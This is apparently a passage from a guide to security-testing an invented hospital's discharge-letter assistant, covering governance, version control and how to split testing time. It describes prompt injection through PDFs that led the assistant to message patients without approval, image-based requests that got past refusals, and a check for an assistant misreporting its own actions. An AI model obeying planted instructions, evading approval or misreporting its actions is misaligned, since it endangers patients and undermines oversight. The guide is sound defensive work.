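| Rogue agents | Compare the assistant's account of its actions with the tools' logs; time how long staff take to switch it off |

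Memory tests have to run over several sessions, because a planted statement may not affect the conversation in which it arrives. Testers plant a statement through each route that can write to memory, close the session and start a new one with an ordinary request. If the statement changes the result, they check whether the memory records its source and whether deleting the statement restores normal behaviour.

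The hospital's assistant works alone, but the hospital might later connect it to another supplier's booking agent. The testers would then send the booking agent a forged message that claims to come from the assistant, and resend an old, genuine one. The booking agent should reject both. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and having the agents authenticate each call. This proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has followed a hidden instruction still has a valid identity. The booking agent therefore also has to check whether the original user may make that booking. The testers would check this by sending a properly authenticated request on behalf of a user who may not make it.

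The same guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. The hospital's plan is hard to reconcile with this advice, since discharge letters contain medical records and mistakes in them can injure people. If the hospital goes ahead, it has good reason to let the assistant prepare messages and bookings without being able to send or confirm them.

### The flaw in the hospital's messaging tool

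In the invented example, the system prompt instructs the assistant to get a clinician's approval before messaging a patient. The testers begin by asking the assistant 50 times to send a message immediately, and every time it asks for approval first. This result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and none of the requests was hostile.

The testers then put 20 PDFs into the test index, each with a differently worded hidden instruction to message a fictitious patient. They run an ordinary request for a letter ten times with each PDF. In 14 of the 200 runs, or 7%, the assistant sends the message without anyone's approval. All 14 come from three of the PDFs, so an attacker who found one of those wordings would succeed far more often than 7% of the time.

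Finally, the testers leave out the model and call the messaging tool with the assistant's credentials:

| Direct call to the messaging tool | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the current patient, with the clinician's approval | Sent | Sent |
| The same message, without approval | Rejected | Sent |
| Message to a patient on another ward | Rejected | Sent |
| Message to a number that is in no patient's record | Rejected | Rejected |
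| 500 messages in ten minutes | Stopped at a limit | All sent |

The tool has no approval field, so it receives identical calls in the first two rows and cannot treat them differently. The approval exists only as a sentence in the prompt. The tool runs on a service account that can write to any patient, and its log attributes every message to that account.

The testers report that the assistant can message any patient without a clinician's approval. They rate the severity high because an outsider can trigger the flaw with a PDF and the message comes from the hospital's own number. The manager of the messaging service owns the finding. Stricter wording in the system prompt might lower the 7%, but it would not change any result in the table.

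The engineers should fix this in the application and the messaging tool. When a clinician presses the approval button, the application should create a record containing the clinician's identity, the patient and the exact text. The model must not be able to create this record. The messaging tool should check the record, take the phone number from the patient's file, send the message once and mark the approval as used. The service account should lose its general access, and the tool should obtain a short-lived credential for that clinician and that patient. The tool also needs an hourly limit. Until the engineers finish, the hospital can switch off automatic sending and have clinicians send the messages themselves.

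In the retest, the testers repeat the direct calls and add two more, one with an approval that has already been used and one with a message whose text has changed since it was approved. They then run the 20 PDFs again. The model may still propose unapproved messages in some runs, but the tool should send none of them. A clinician in a hurry could still approve a misleading message, so the testers also recommend fixed templates for appointment messages. The software fills in only the date, time and place from the booking system.

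## Assessing governance

Once the engineers repair the messaging tool, it will reject any message that no clinician has approved. But an engineer who can change the tool's code can also remove that check. The authority to change the system, approve its use, override its output or stop it crosses the governance boundary, as do the supplier's claims about its service.

Assessors start with the inventory, since nobody can approve a change to a part that is missing from it. OWASP's *General controls* recommends, at minimum, listing an organisation's current and planned uses of AI, then working out the threats, the controls and who is responsible for them. In the invented hospital example, the list must also include the model version, system prompt, document sources and tools, each with a named owner. Assessors compare this list with the supplier's invoices and the software actually running. They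 then ask who may approve changes to the model and the prompt, how the hospital and its supplier divide the security work, and whether clinicians can overrule the assistant in practice. They also ask what happens after an incident and which other AI tools staff use without permission.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence about governance is a document showing that a policy exists. Statements from the people who are supposed to follow the policy are better, and a test showing that the policy is followed in practice is better still. The table gives examples of each for the hospital.

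| Claim | A policy exists | People say they follow it | A test shows that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the model or prompt without approval | Signed change procedure | Engineers describe the last three changes | An unapproved change fails |
| Staff can stop the assistant quickly | On-call list and instructions | The night manager explains whom to phone | Testers time an unannounced shutdown |
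| Clinicians check every draft | Rule in the staff handbook | Clinicians say they read each letter | Clinicians catch errors planted in fictitious letters |
| The supplier deletes prompts after 30 days | Contract term | The supplier's answer to a questionnaire | An independent auditor inspects the supplier's storage |

The hospital cannot carry out the last test itself. If the supplier has no auditor's report, the claim stays at the second grade, and the assessors should record it that way.

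Other evidence is still necessary after a good test result. The unapproved change might fail only because one careful engineer reviews everything, and that engineer could leave. A written policy makes the review part of the next engineer's job. Interviews can reveal workarounds that no tester would think of, especially if the assessor asks what happened the last time somebody changed the prompt, since people usually say yes when asked whether they follow the procedure.

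### Interview questions and shared controls

Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions for the controls in their framework, sorted by environment, platform, model and data. Each question has an expected answer with blanks to fill in. For example, the assessor asks which permissions each role has and whether any role has more than it needs. The expected answer states whether users have only the access their duties require and leaves a space for the actual permissions. For the insider threat programme, Kressel and colleagues warn that the interviewee will probably refer the assessor to another group or document.

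The questions help assessors who know ordinary software but not AI. However, they produce only the second grade of evidence, and some suggest the desired answer. For example, the question about whether the system enforces access control before each request comes with the expected answer that it does, followed by a blank for the method. An assessor can get better evidence by asking to see the record behind the answer, such as a list, exported that morning, of every account and its permissions.

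The question sets also have gaps that affect a hosted model. One question is about how the organisation manages changes to its models, but the questions about the required contents of a change request cover only the environment and the platform. A supply-chain question is about how the organisation makes sure that changes to an outside model cause no harm. The expected answer is that staff review changes before they reach the live system, but the customer may be unable to hold a change back when the supplier runs the model. Another question is about whether suppliers have agreed to report security compromises, but it does not cover ordinary version changes. The framework's list of 100 affected controls includes none from the NIST catalogue's incident-response family, so assessors need their own questions on that subject.

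Many of the answers will involve the supplier, because most controls on a hosted model are hybrid, with a part for each side. US federal agencies distinguish these from common controls, which an organisation provides once for many systems to share. Kressel and colleagues expect controls on an AI service to be hybrid even when the service runs on the organisation's own premises. The hospital and the supplier might divide four controls like this:

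| Control | Part inherited from the supplier | The hospital's own part | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement | Limits which supplier staff can reach the model | Issues and withdraws the hospital's keys | A former contractor's key still works |
| Event logging | Records requests to the model | Records users, documents, approvals and actions | Nothing links the two records |
| Backup | Keeps earlier model versions | Keeps earlier prompts, settings and indexes | The hospital restores an old prompt, but the supplier has retired the model it was written for |
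| Change control | Tests each new model version | Tests the assistant with that version | The supplier's notice reaches nobody who can act on it |

The hospital and the supplier may each do their own part well and still leave a gap between them. To test the logging, for example, the assessors send one marked request and ask both organisations to find it. If the supplier can identify the request only by a number that the hospital never stored, an investigator cannot connect the two records.

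### Testing who can change or stop the system

Engineers usually try out changes in staging, a copy of the system that no patient depends on. To test change approval, an engineer working with the assessors submits a new model version to staging without an approval and tries to release it. The release software should block it. The engineer tries again with an approval from someone who lacks the authority, a self-approval, and a valid approval for a different version. The engineer should repeat these attempts through any emergency route that skips the usual steps, because an attacker would probably choose that route.

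The test should also cover the system prompt. An engineer may regard changing one sentence as a minor edit, even if that sentence tells the assistant which notes to leave out of a letter. If an unapproved change goes through and a reviewer notices it the next day, the finding should state that the hospital can detect such changes but cannot prevent them.

Assessors can also test whether someone could fake the authority to change a prompt. With the hospital's permission, they send an engineer an urgent request for a prompt change that appears to come from the manager in charge. The engineer should confirm the request through another channel, such as by calling the manager on a known phone number. The report describes how the procedure worked without naming the engineer. Mökander and colleagues similarly advise auditors to distinguish accountability from blame, because audits work best when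 the organisation helps to look for problems.

To find out how quickly the hospital can stop the assistant, the testers phone the on-call number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, report suspicious messages and start a clock. They stop it when every tool rejects the assistant's credentials. This can be long after somebody presses the button, because credentials issued earlier may keep working until they expire:

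exposure = time to reach someone + time to decide + time to revoke + remaining life of old credentials

Suppose these take 25, 10, 5 and 60 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes. With a limit of 30 messages an hour, an attacker could send another 50 messages in that time. Credentials that expire after 10 minutes would halve both the time and the number of messages, while pressing the button faster would save at most 5 minutes.

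For the tracing test, the testers choose one letter at random from a trial with fictitious patients. Staff must identify the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the clinician who signed the letter, and the manager who approved that version and prompt for use. OWASP recommends being able to trace the combination of code, settings, training data and model, to find faults and to return to an earlier version. The testers then name a clinic's PDF that turned out to be false and ask staff for every letter that used it. In a real incident, the hospital would need that list to know which patients to phone.

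An incident rehearsal combines these tasks. Suppose a clinic reports that an intruder has controlled its email account since last Tuesday. The team has to remove the clinic's recent PDFs from the index, find the affected letters and messages, decide whether to stop the assistant, and keep discharging patients without it. Talking through the scenario can expose missing phone numbers and disputed responsibilities. The team also needs to restore an earlier index and prompt in staging, since an untested backup may not work. The supplier should take part because it holds some of the logs. Somebody also has to know which authorities to inform. OWASP mentions possible reporting duties under Article 73 of the EU AI Act and under NIS2, an EU cyber security law.

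### Human oversight and unapproved AI

The hospital relies on clinicians to catch wrong letters, so their review needs testing too. When an organisation uses human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires it to build, verify and maintain technical measures that support the oversight. In a simulated shift, clinicians might review 20 fictitious drafts, four of which contain a wrong dose or another patient's test result. The assessors count the errors the clinicians catch and time each review. If clinicians sign two-page letters eight seconds after opening them, their review adds little protection.

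Clinicians also need a practical way to overrule the assistant. If rejecting a draft means typing the whole letter at the end of a shift, some will sign a draft they have doubts about. The assessors can watch someone reject a draft and measure how much time this adds.

Some staff may use AI tools that the hospital has not approved. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot, the notes leave the hospital by a route not shown on its data-flow diagram. The doctor may then copy the chatbot's summary into the patient's record, where the hospital's own assistant later retrieves it as an ordinary note. Any mistake in the summary can end up in the discharge letter.

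OWASP suggests a survey of current AI use as an early step in governance. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the survey is anonymous. Network records can show which AI services the hospital's computers contact, and expense claims can reveal subscriptions, but neither covers personal phones. Testers can paste fictitious notes into a public chatbot from a ward computer to see whether anything blocks or records the transfer. The inventory should include AI functions that suppliers have added to software the hospital already owns, because these may be in use without anyone at the hospital having chosen them.

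A ban on public chatbots could push their use onto personal phones, where the hospital can't see it. If the survey shows that doctors mostly use the chatbots to shorten long letters, adding that function to the approved assistant may work better than a ban.

### Auditing the supplier's governance

The hospital cannot stage an unapproved change inside its supplier's company, but independent auditors could examine the supplier's procedures, as Mökander and colleagues propose for companies that develop language models. Their governance audit examines how a company works, while their model and application audits examine how the technology performs. In a governance audit, the auditors review the company's management structures and quality controls. They also create a dated record of the model's development, including its purpose, design choices, training data and tests, and map who is responsible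 for what. They need access to the company's premises, documents and staff under confidentiality agreements.

Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits provide effective assurance only when they are coordinated. A company with sound procedures can still produce a model that leaks data, and a model that passes its own tests can fail in an application its developer never considered. A governance audit might reveal, for example, that the hospital's supplier tests its original models but not its customers' fine-tuned versions. The hospital's testers would then know that nobody else had looked for leaked letters. When they found some, they would need to tell the supplier, because other customers' models might have the same problem.

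The full report of a governance audit usually stays with the company's management, although auditors can prepare extracts for regulators and customers. The hospital should ask for an extract and check which service, version and period the audit covers. An audit of the supplier's public chatbot would be poor evidence about a fine-tuned model on separate servers. Mökander and colleagues leave out governance audits of organisations that build applications on a model, because the number of such organisations would make the audits difficult to carry out. The hospital is one of those organisations, and an audit of its supplier would not cover the hospital's own approvals and incident plans.

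### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the protections must address data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review includes AI in medical devices in this later group.

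If the hospital is in the EU, it needs legal advice on whether its assistant counts as high-risk, since a program that only drafts letters may belong to neither of the EU AI Act's high-risk groups. It should also ask whether it has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. ETSI notes that organisations can become providers under the Act when they change a system, and the hospital has had its model fine-tuned.

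Complying with the Act would not cover every security concern. OWASP notes that the Act addresses harm to people and society but not, for instance, the protection of company secrets. OWASP also describes the Act as more outcome-based than older security standards, so organisations need to show that they have reduced the risks sufficiently. A list of controls is unlikely to be enough to show this, but test results can help.

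The UK government plans to update its voluntary code of practice to match the ETSI standard developed from it, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a summary by the industry association techUK. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters when an organisation writes the standard into a contract.

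| Subject | ETSI requires | ETSI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A full list of assets and their connections | No further measure |
| Changes | Version control; new evaluations of released models before use; notice to users before a model update | A log of prompt changes; new security tests after a major update |
| Human oversight | Technical measures that support it, where it serves as a control | Outputs that people can easily assess |
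| Incidents | Tested plans for incident management and recovery | The ability to restore a known good state |
| Outside providers | A due diligence assessment | Checking that the provider follows the standard |

The standard requires the hospital, as the system's operator, to tell users before it updates a model. Developers must notify operators of security updates, but for other model changes the standard only recommends that they help operators respond, for example with early access and interfaces that let customers select a version. A hospital could therefore fail to warn its clinicians because its supplier never warned the hospital. A contract can close this gap by requiring the supplier to give notice of every model change.

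In the United States, NIST is developing overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system. The project is currently titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its title used the phrase "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it because an executive order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project covers five uses, including language-model assistants and single agents, which are both relevant to the hospital. NIST had aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, but so far it has released only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. For now, an assessor has to adapt the general catalogue, with help from work such as that of Kressel and colleagues.

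### Whether governance review is only paperwork

Security testers sometimes object that reviewing governance is paperwork and belongs in an audit. They have a point when the assessor only collects policies, because a signed policy doesn't stop an attacker, and time spent checking its formatting would be better spent on the messaging tool. Auditors are also better placed to judge whether a hospital trains its staff every year or runs its committees properly.

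Attempting to release an unapproved model and timing how long a credential keeps working are both technical tests with clear results. An annual auditor who samples documents from the whole hospital may never run either test on this assistant. The other tests also depend on governance, because if somebody can replace the model the day after the assessment, the measured leak rate describes a model no longer in use.

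An assessor can limit the work by examining only the policies and claims that, if false, could benefit an attacker or would make a test result unreliable. The rest can go to the auditors. If an audit has already produced relevant evidence, the assessor can use it after checking its date and scope.

Testers can send thousands of prompts to a model, but they can make an unexpected night call to the on-call manager only once or twice before everyone expects it. One fast response doesn't establish how staff will respond months later. Once the system has been running for a while, an audit can partly make up for the small number of governance tests by examining records of many past changes and incidents.

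### The flaw in the hospital's version control

In the invented example, the supplier's contract allows it to update the model "to improve the service". The supplier must give notice of price changes and of the service closing, but not of new versions. Fine-tuning doesn't protect the hospital from unannounced changes, because the supplier may repeat it on a newer original model. The supplier would need to keep the 20,000 letters to do that, so the assessors also ask where the letters are and who can read them.

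The interviews show that the software team expects the purchasing department to pass on any notice from the supplier, but the purchasing department thinks the supplier writes directly to the software team.

The testers then check what would happen if the model version changed. In staging, they replace the model with a short program that returns ordinary letters with an unfamiliar version label. They also ask the supplier to send a practice notice to the address in the contract.

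| Check | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from an unapproved version | Application rejects it and raises an alarm | Application accepts it |
| Log entry for that answer | Exact version | General product name only |
| Practice notice from the supplier | Reaches the assistant's owner within a day | Goes to the mailbox of an employee who has left |
| New security tests | A named person starts them before the version goes live | Nobody has this task |

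The testers report that the supplier can replace the model without the hospital noticing or testing it again. They rate the severity medium because a new version does not by itself give an attacker access, and the repaired messaging tool will reject unapproved messages whichever model proposes them. The rating would be high if the hospital still relied on the model to ask for approval. The hospital's chief information officer is responsible for the finding because the repair involves both the contract and the software.

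The new contract should let the hospital stay on a fixed version, promise 60 days' notice of any replacement, and provide early access for testing. The supplier should send notices to a mailbox that several people read. The application needs to request the approved version by its exact label, record the label with every answer, and reject answers from any other version. The hospital also needs a named person to run the tests and a manager to approve the result.

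The version label is a claim by the supplier, so the hospital still needs the weekly comparison of the model's answers. With 50 varied prompts, each comparison would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of revealing a new fault that affects 5% of answers, assuming the answers are independent and someone recognises the fault. The comparison would probably miss a fault that affects one answer in a thousand.

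When a new version arrives, the testers need to repeat only the tests that depend on the model's behaviour, including the search for memorised letters and the runs with hidden instructions in PDFs. The results of the direct calls to the messaging tool and the permission checks on the index remain valid as long as the code, settings and data labels of the tool and index stay the same. If the testers list in advance which tests to repeat, the work is more likely to fit into the 60 days.

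If the hospital stays on one version, it keeps any weakness that the supplier has fixed in a newer one. The contract therefore needs an exception for urgent security repairs, with same-day notice. The hospital can switch off messaging and booking until a short set of tests is complete, while clinicians keep using the drafts.

To retest the repair, the testers send another answer with an unfamiliar version label, which the application should reject and raise an alarm. They ask for a second practice notice and time how long it takes to reach the person who runs the tests. They then submit an urgent security update in staging and check that messaging and booking stay off until the responsible manager approves the results.

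## Why breadth comes before depth

Suppose the hospital in the invented example can pay for 20 days of testing. The testers could spend all 20 on the fine-tuned model, or they could spend five days at each of the four trust boundaries. Breadth first means testing every boundary to some extent before examining any of them in depth. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one usable route into the system.
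2. Before testing, nobody knows which boundary is weakest.
3. The longer testers work at one boundary, the less each further day finds.
4. Some attacks exist only across several boundaries.

Each premise has exceptions, which help to show when testers should stop spreading their time and concentrate it.

### One usable route is enough

When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell. Criminals then withdrew money with cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. Böhme and Moore (2010) call this pattern the iterated weakest link. Attackers use the easiest way in until defenders close it, then switch to the next easiest.

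AI products also offer attackers a choice of routes. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters, databases and cloud services around the model will probably miss important weaknesses. They cite research showing that an attacker could accurately reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, because the encrypted traffic revealed the length of each token. The attack did not exploit a weakness in the models, so even 20 days of testing them would have missed it. Only a more secure way of transmitting the answers could prevent it.

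However, an attacker will use a route only if it leads to something worth the effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical goal of security as making an attack cost more than it would bring in. In some systems, an attacker must also get past several controls in turn, so one flaw isn't enough. An assessor could reasonably skip a boundary if a failure there would harm nobody. But in the hospital, a failure at any of the four boundaries could expose patient records or corrupt letters and messages.

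### Nobody knows the weakest boundary in advance

In one of its operations, Microsoft tested a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they placed the instructions in an image. They found this difference by trying various techniques on both kinds of input.

Experience doesn't always help with such predictions. The UK banks correctly expected domestic losses from lost and stolen cards to fall, but losses on purchases made without the card rose much more than they had forecast. A hospital with a new assistant has no fraud figures of its own on which to base a prediction.

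Still, assessors already know from the threat model which assets matter, and Cowan's formula ranks the flow of PDFs from clinics near the top. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that some tests are pointless for particular models. A small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, in which case an attacker cannot use that encoding to get around its restrictions. They also point out that the same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

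This knowledge is mostly about how much harm a flaw would do, and less about whether the flaw exists. The hospital's managers could have worked out that a false message to a patient would be serious, but not that the messaging tool would send one without approval.

### Each further day finds less

The best measurements of diminishing returns come from fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. M. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time, but finding additional bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. If each additional bug requires a doubling, a fuzzer that starts with one machine needs 16 to find four more bugs in the same time.

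Böhme and Falk explain this with a formula for the expected number of different flaws after n random inputs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers flaw i. The fuzzer finds the common flaws early, and then only the rarer ones can add to the total. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the most common flaw, and each further flaw is half as likely as the one before. The first flaw takes about 1,000 inputs to find on average, and the eleventh takes about a million.

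This pattern depends on some flaws being much rarer than others, so it doesn't hold if only one flaw remains or if all the flaws are equally easy to find. It also assumes that the testers keep the same fuzzer. Practitioners told Böhme and Falk that a better method can cut the effort required by orders of magnitude, for example by generating inputs that follow the program's expected format. Persistence sometimes helps too. Additional effort led to an unexpected jump in coverage for the software library libxml2, although for the network program Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

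Böhme and Falk did not test AI models, so their exponential law applies here only by analogy. The closest equivalent in the hospital's assessment is software that sends thousands of random variations of an attack to the model. Its returns will probably fall in a similar way, but not necessarily at the same rate. A human tester who thinks of a new kind of attack is more like someone switching to a better fuzzer. For example, CAISI developed a new attack that worked far more often than the existing ones. Direct calls to a tool differ because returns drop to almost nothing once the testers have tried every operation on their list.

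*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues) describes an experiment comparing breadth with depth. Twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command formed two teams and looked for bugs in OpenWrt, an operating system used in internet routers. For four days, one team studied two programs in depth while the other chose from about 1,000 and gave up quickly on difficult ones. The teams then swapped methods. Both prepared programs for fuzzing, and the investigators ran each prepared test three times for 24 hours. Each round of runs found 23 to 49 distinct bugs with the broad method and two to four with the deep one.

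The comparison was lopsided because 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and the two were harder than average to analyse. The investigators also led the teams, which could have influenced the result. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that real systems offer the same wide choice of targets. The hospital has four boundaries rather than 1,000 programs, so it should not expect a tenfold gain.

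Two of their observations are more useful to the hospital than the bug counts. First, the investigators had picked the two programs as obvious targets because both accept network connections by default, yet neither team found any bugs in one of them. Second, the more time the people working in depth spent on one component, the more they ignored the others, including places where automated tools might have found bugs with little effort.

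### Attacks that cross boundaries

Microsoft's testers often combined several techniques. In one operation, they learned about a product's internal functions, planted instructions that led the product to write a program using those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data. Testing only the model's answers would not have shown where the data could end up.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current testing concentrates on flaws in models and overlooks how models interact with their users and surroundings. It recommends testing the whole system as well as the model, starting when an organisation first plans the system, but it reports no experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe real operations but don't report how many of their findings depended on several components. The evidence therefore shows that attacks involving several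 components exist, but not how common they are.

The invented hospital has one. Each of the four boundaries contributes a link that could look minor to a tester who saw nothing else:

| Link in the chain | Boundary | How it might look on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The index accepts a PDF that appears to come from an outside clinic | Data | A stray document that a clinician may notice |
| Text in the PDF steers the assistant | Model | An odd sentence in a draft |
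| The messaging tool obeys the assistant | Application | Harmless as long as the assistant asks for approval |
| Nobody reviews the tool's log | Governance | A missing routine that has caused no trouble |

Before the engineers repair anything, the testers try the whole chain in a test copy with fictitious patients. They use one of the three PDF wordings that worked earlier, which together produced unapproved messages in 47% of their runs. They email the PDF from outside, ask for a discharge letter in the usual way, and repeat the request until a message arrives on their own phone. The staff who would monitor the live system have access to the test log, but a week later nobody has asked about the message, so in real use the hospital might first hear of the attack from a patient.

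If the hospital secured only the messaging tool, it would break the chain and stop these messages, but the same PDF could still lead to a false dose in a letter, which requires no tool. Testers who cover all four boundaries may still miss the chain, especially if four teams write separate reports, so someone has to compare the findings and try the complete route.

### Dividing 20 days

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose each boundary has a probability q of containing one serious flaw. After t days of testing, the chance that the testers have missed an existing flaw is e^(−0.2t), and the hospital fixes every flaw they find. The chance that at least one serious flaw remains is

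1 − (1 − q₁e^(−0.2t₁)) × (1 − q₂e^(−0.2t₂)) × (1 − q₃e^(−0.2t₃)) × (1 − q₄e^(−0.2t₄))

Suppose each of the four boundaries has a 50% chance of containing a flaw (q = 0.5). If the testers spend all 20 days at one boundary, they will almost certainly find any flaw there, but each of the other three still has a 50% chance of containing one. The chance that at least one flaw remains is then 88%. If they spend five days at each boundary, the chance of a remaining flaw is about 18% per boundary and 56% across all four.

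The table also includes a mixed plan, which spends two days at every boundary and the other 12 days at the boundary the assessor considers weakest. The percentages in every row but the last are the chance that at least one serious flaw remains.

| Situation | 20 days at one boundary | Five days at each | Two days at each, then 12 at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 everywhere | 88% | 56% | 72% |
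| q = 0.9 at one boundary and 0.05 at the others; the assessor picks the right one | 16% | 37% | 15% |
| The same, but the assessor picks a wrong one | 91% | 37% | 63% |
| q = 0.5 everywhere, and an attack needs flaws at all four (chance that it remains possible) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Concentrating on one boundary works better than an equal split when the assessor has good reason to suspect that boundary, but the penalty for a wrong guess is large. With these numbers, spending all 20 days at one boundary is better than an equal split only if the assessor picks the right one more than about 72% of the time. Even when the guess is right, the mixed plan does slightly better than spending every day there, because the last few days at a heavily tested boundary achieve less than the first two days at another.

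In general, an extra day of testing reduces the total risk most at the boundary with the highest remaining chance of a flaw. When q is 0.9 at one boundary and 0.05 at the rest, the best plan is almost 16 days at the suspect boundary and about a day and a half at each of the others.

If an attack needs flaws at all four boundaries, the chance that all four remain is 0.5⁴ × e^(−0.2 × 20), or about 0.1%, however the testers divide the 20 days. If testing were faster at one boundary, they should spend all their time there to break the chain. The hospital's chain doesn't fit this case perfectly, because an unread log isn't necessary for the first message and only lets the attack continue for longer.

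Returns fall in this calculation because the longer the testers work, the more likely they are to have found the flaw already. They have a 63% chance of finding an existing flaw in the first five days, but only a 3% chance of finding it in the last five of 20. The calculation doesn't depend on Böhme and Falk's exponential law, which fails when there is only one flaw to find.

The numbers also depend on the four flaws being independent, equally harmful and equally easy to find. In practice, an assessor should give more time to a boundary where a flaw could injure patients than to one where it would delay letters.

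### False assurance and specialist knowledge

A short test can make managers too confident. In the equal-split example, suppose the testers spend five days at a boundary and find nothing. The chance of a serious flaw there is still 27%, down from 50%. If they find nothing at any of the four boundaries, there is a 71% chance that at least one has a serious flaw. The table gives a lower figure, 56%, because it also includes cases where testers find flaws and the hospital fixes them.

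A manager who sees four green ticks is unlikely to guess 71%, so the report should state how long the testers spent at each boundary, what they tried and what they left out. It can accurately say "we found no serious flaw in five days", but not "the data boundary is secure". Deep testing of a single boundary can also mislead if readers take a thorough report on the model as a verdict on the whole assistant.

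The other serious objection is that specialists find flaws that generalists miss. Nosco and colleagues mention researchers at Google's Project Zero who spent a year on Apple's Safari browser and found 26 bugs, using tools they built for the purpose. Their work required a detailed understanding of the program, which takes time to develop.

Subject knowledge matters as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models judge outputs less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine, and that their team relied on human experts in several operations. If a draft letter recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, a pharmacist would spot it immediately, but a security tester might not.

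Breadth also wastes time if testers need several days to get access to each component and understand it. Suppose this preparation takes four days at each boundary, leaving only one of the five days for testing. With q at 0.5 everywhere, splitting the time equally and concentrating entirely on one boundary would both leave about an 88% chance of a remaining flaw. If preparation took all five days, testers using the equal split would find nothing.

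Nosco and colleagues suggest having less experienced testers do the simplest useful work on many targets, write down what stopped them, and pass the difficult cases to experts. At the hospital, a generalist could try every tool operation and record the unexpected results for a specialist in the messaging software to investigate. Experts can also contribute to the broad tests. For example, a pharmacist might need only half a day to say which errors in a draft would be dangerous.

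### When waiting makes sense

Böhme and Moore present a different challenge. They argue that a defender may do better by leaving some weaknesses alone until attackers reveal which ones matter. In their economic model, a company faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each. It knows only roughly what each attack would cost an attacker. In every round, the attacker chooses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The company sees what happened and can buy more defences before the next round.

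With moderate uncertainty, a company that has only one chance to buy defences chooses 12 and suffers an attack in 2.4% of rounds. A company that can add defences later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but its return on security spending is 53% rather than 31%, because it spends less on defences it doesn't need. If uncertainty is much higher, a company with only one chance buys nothing, whereas one that can add defences later still starts with seven.

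The result depends on the company being able to see and afford its losses. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs $25,000 and the protected asset is worth $1 million. They note that the calculation ignores costs to other people, which may justify public intervention. Some of the hospital's risks fit these conditions. If someone floods the assistant with requests, staff will notice the slow service or the bill, and they can tighten a rough initial limit after the first incident.

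The conditions don't hold for a leak of patient records or a wrong dose. The hospital cannot take back a diagnosis that a stranger has read, the harm falls mostly on patients, and nobody may ever notice a leak through an ordinary-looking answer. The hospital would also learn little about its messaging tool by waiting if nobody reads the log.

Even where waiting is sensible, early testing can improve later decisions. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to security work before release, which it treats as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses while raising the attacker's costs. In Böhme and Moore's figures for a company that can respond later, going from high to moderate uncertainty reduces the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%. A short test at every boundary is well suited to reducing this kind of uncertainty because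 it lets the assessor compare the boundaries.

### A minimum everywhere, then depth

The assessment should therefore include a minimum of testing at every boundary, then go deeper where the evidence suggests weaknesses. The minimum should be a set of checks rather than an equal number of days for each boundary, because calling a tool directly takes minutes and searching for memorised letters takes days. A sensible minimum is to test the most important assumption about each major flow and try at least one complete route from an outsider's input to a harmful result. The supplier's recent test results can shorten the work at the model boundary, but the hospital still has to test its own fine-tuned version.

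Research on how organisations defend themselves offers some support for minimums. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated ransomware attacks on thousands of organisations. Requiring each organisation to invest at least 2% of its resources in security every round produced better overall results than letting each choose the amount that was best for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link problem. The simulation is only an analogy for the hospital, because it modelled separate organisations rather than parts of one system. But a hospital that lets four teams set their own priorities could have a similar coordination problem, which a shared minimum would help address.

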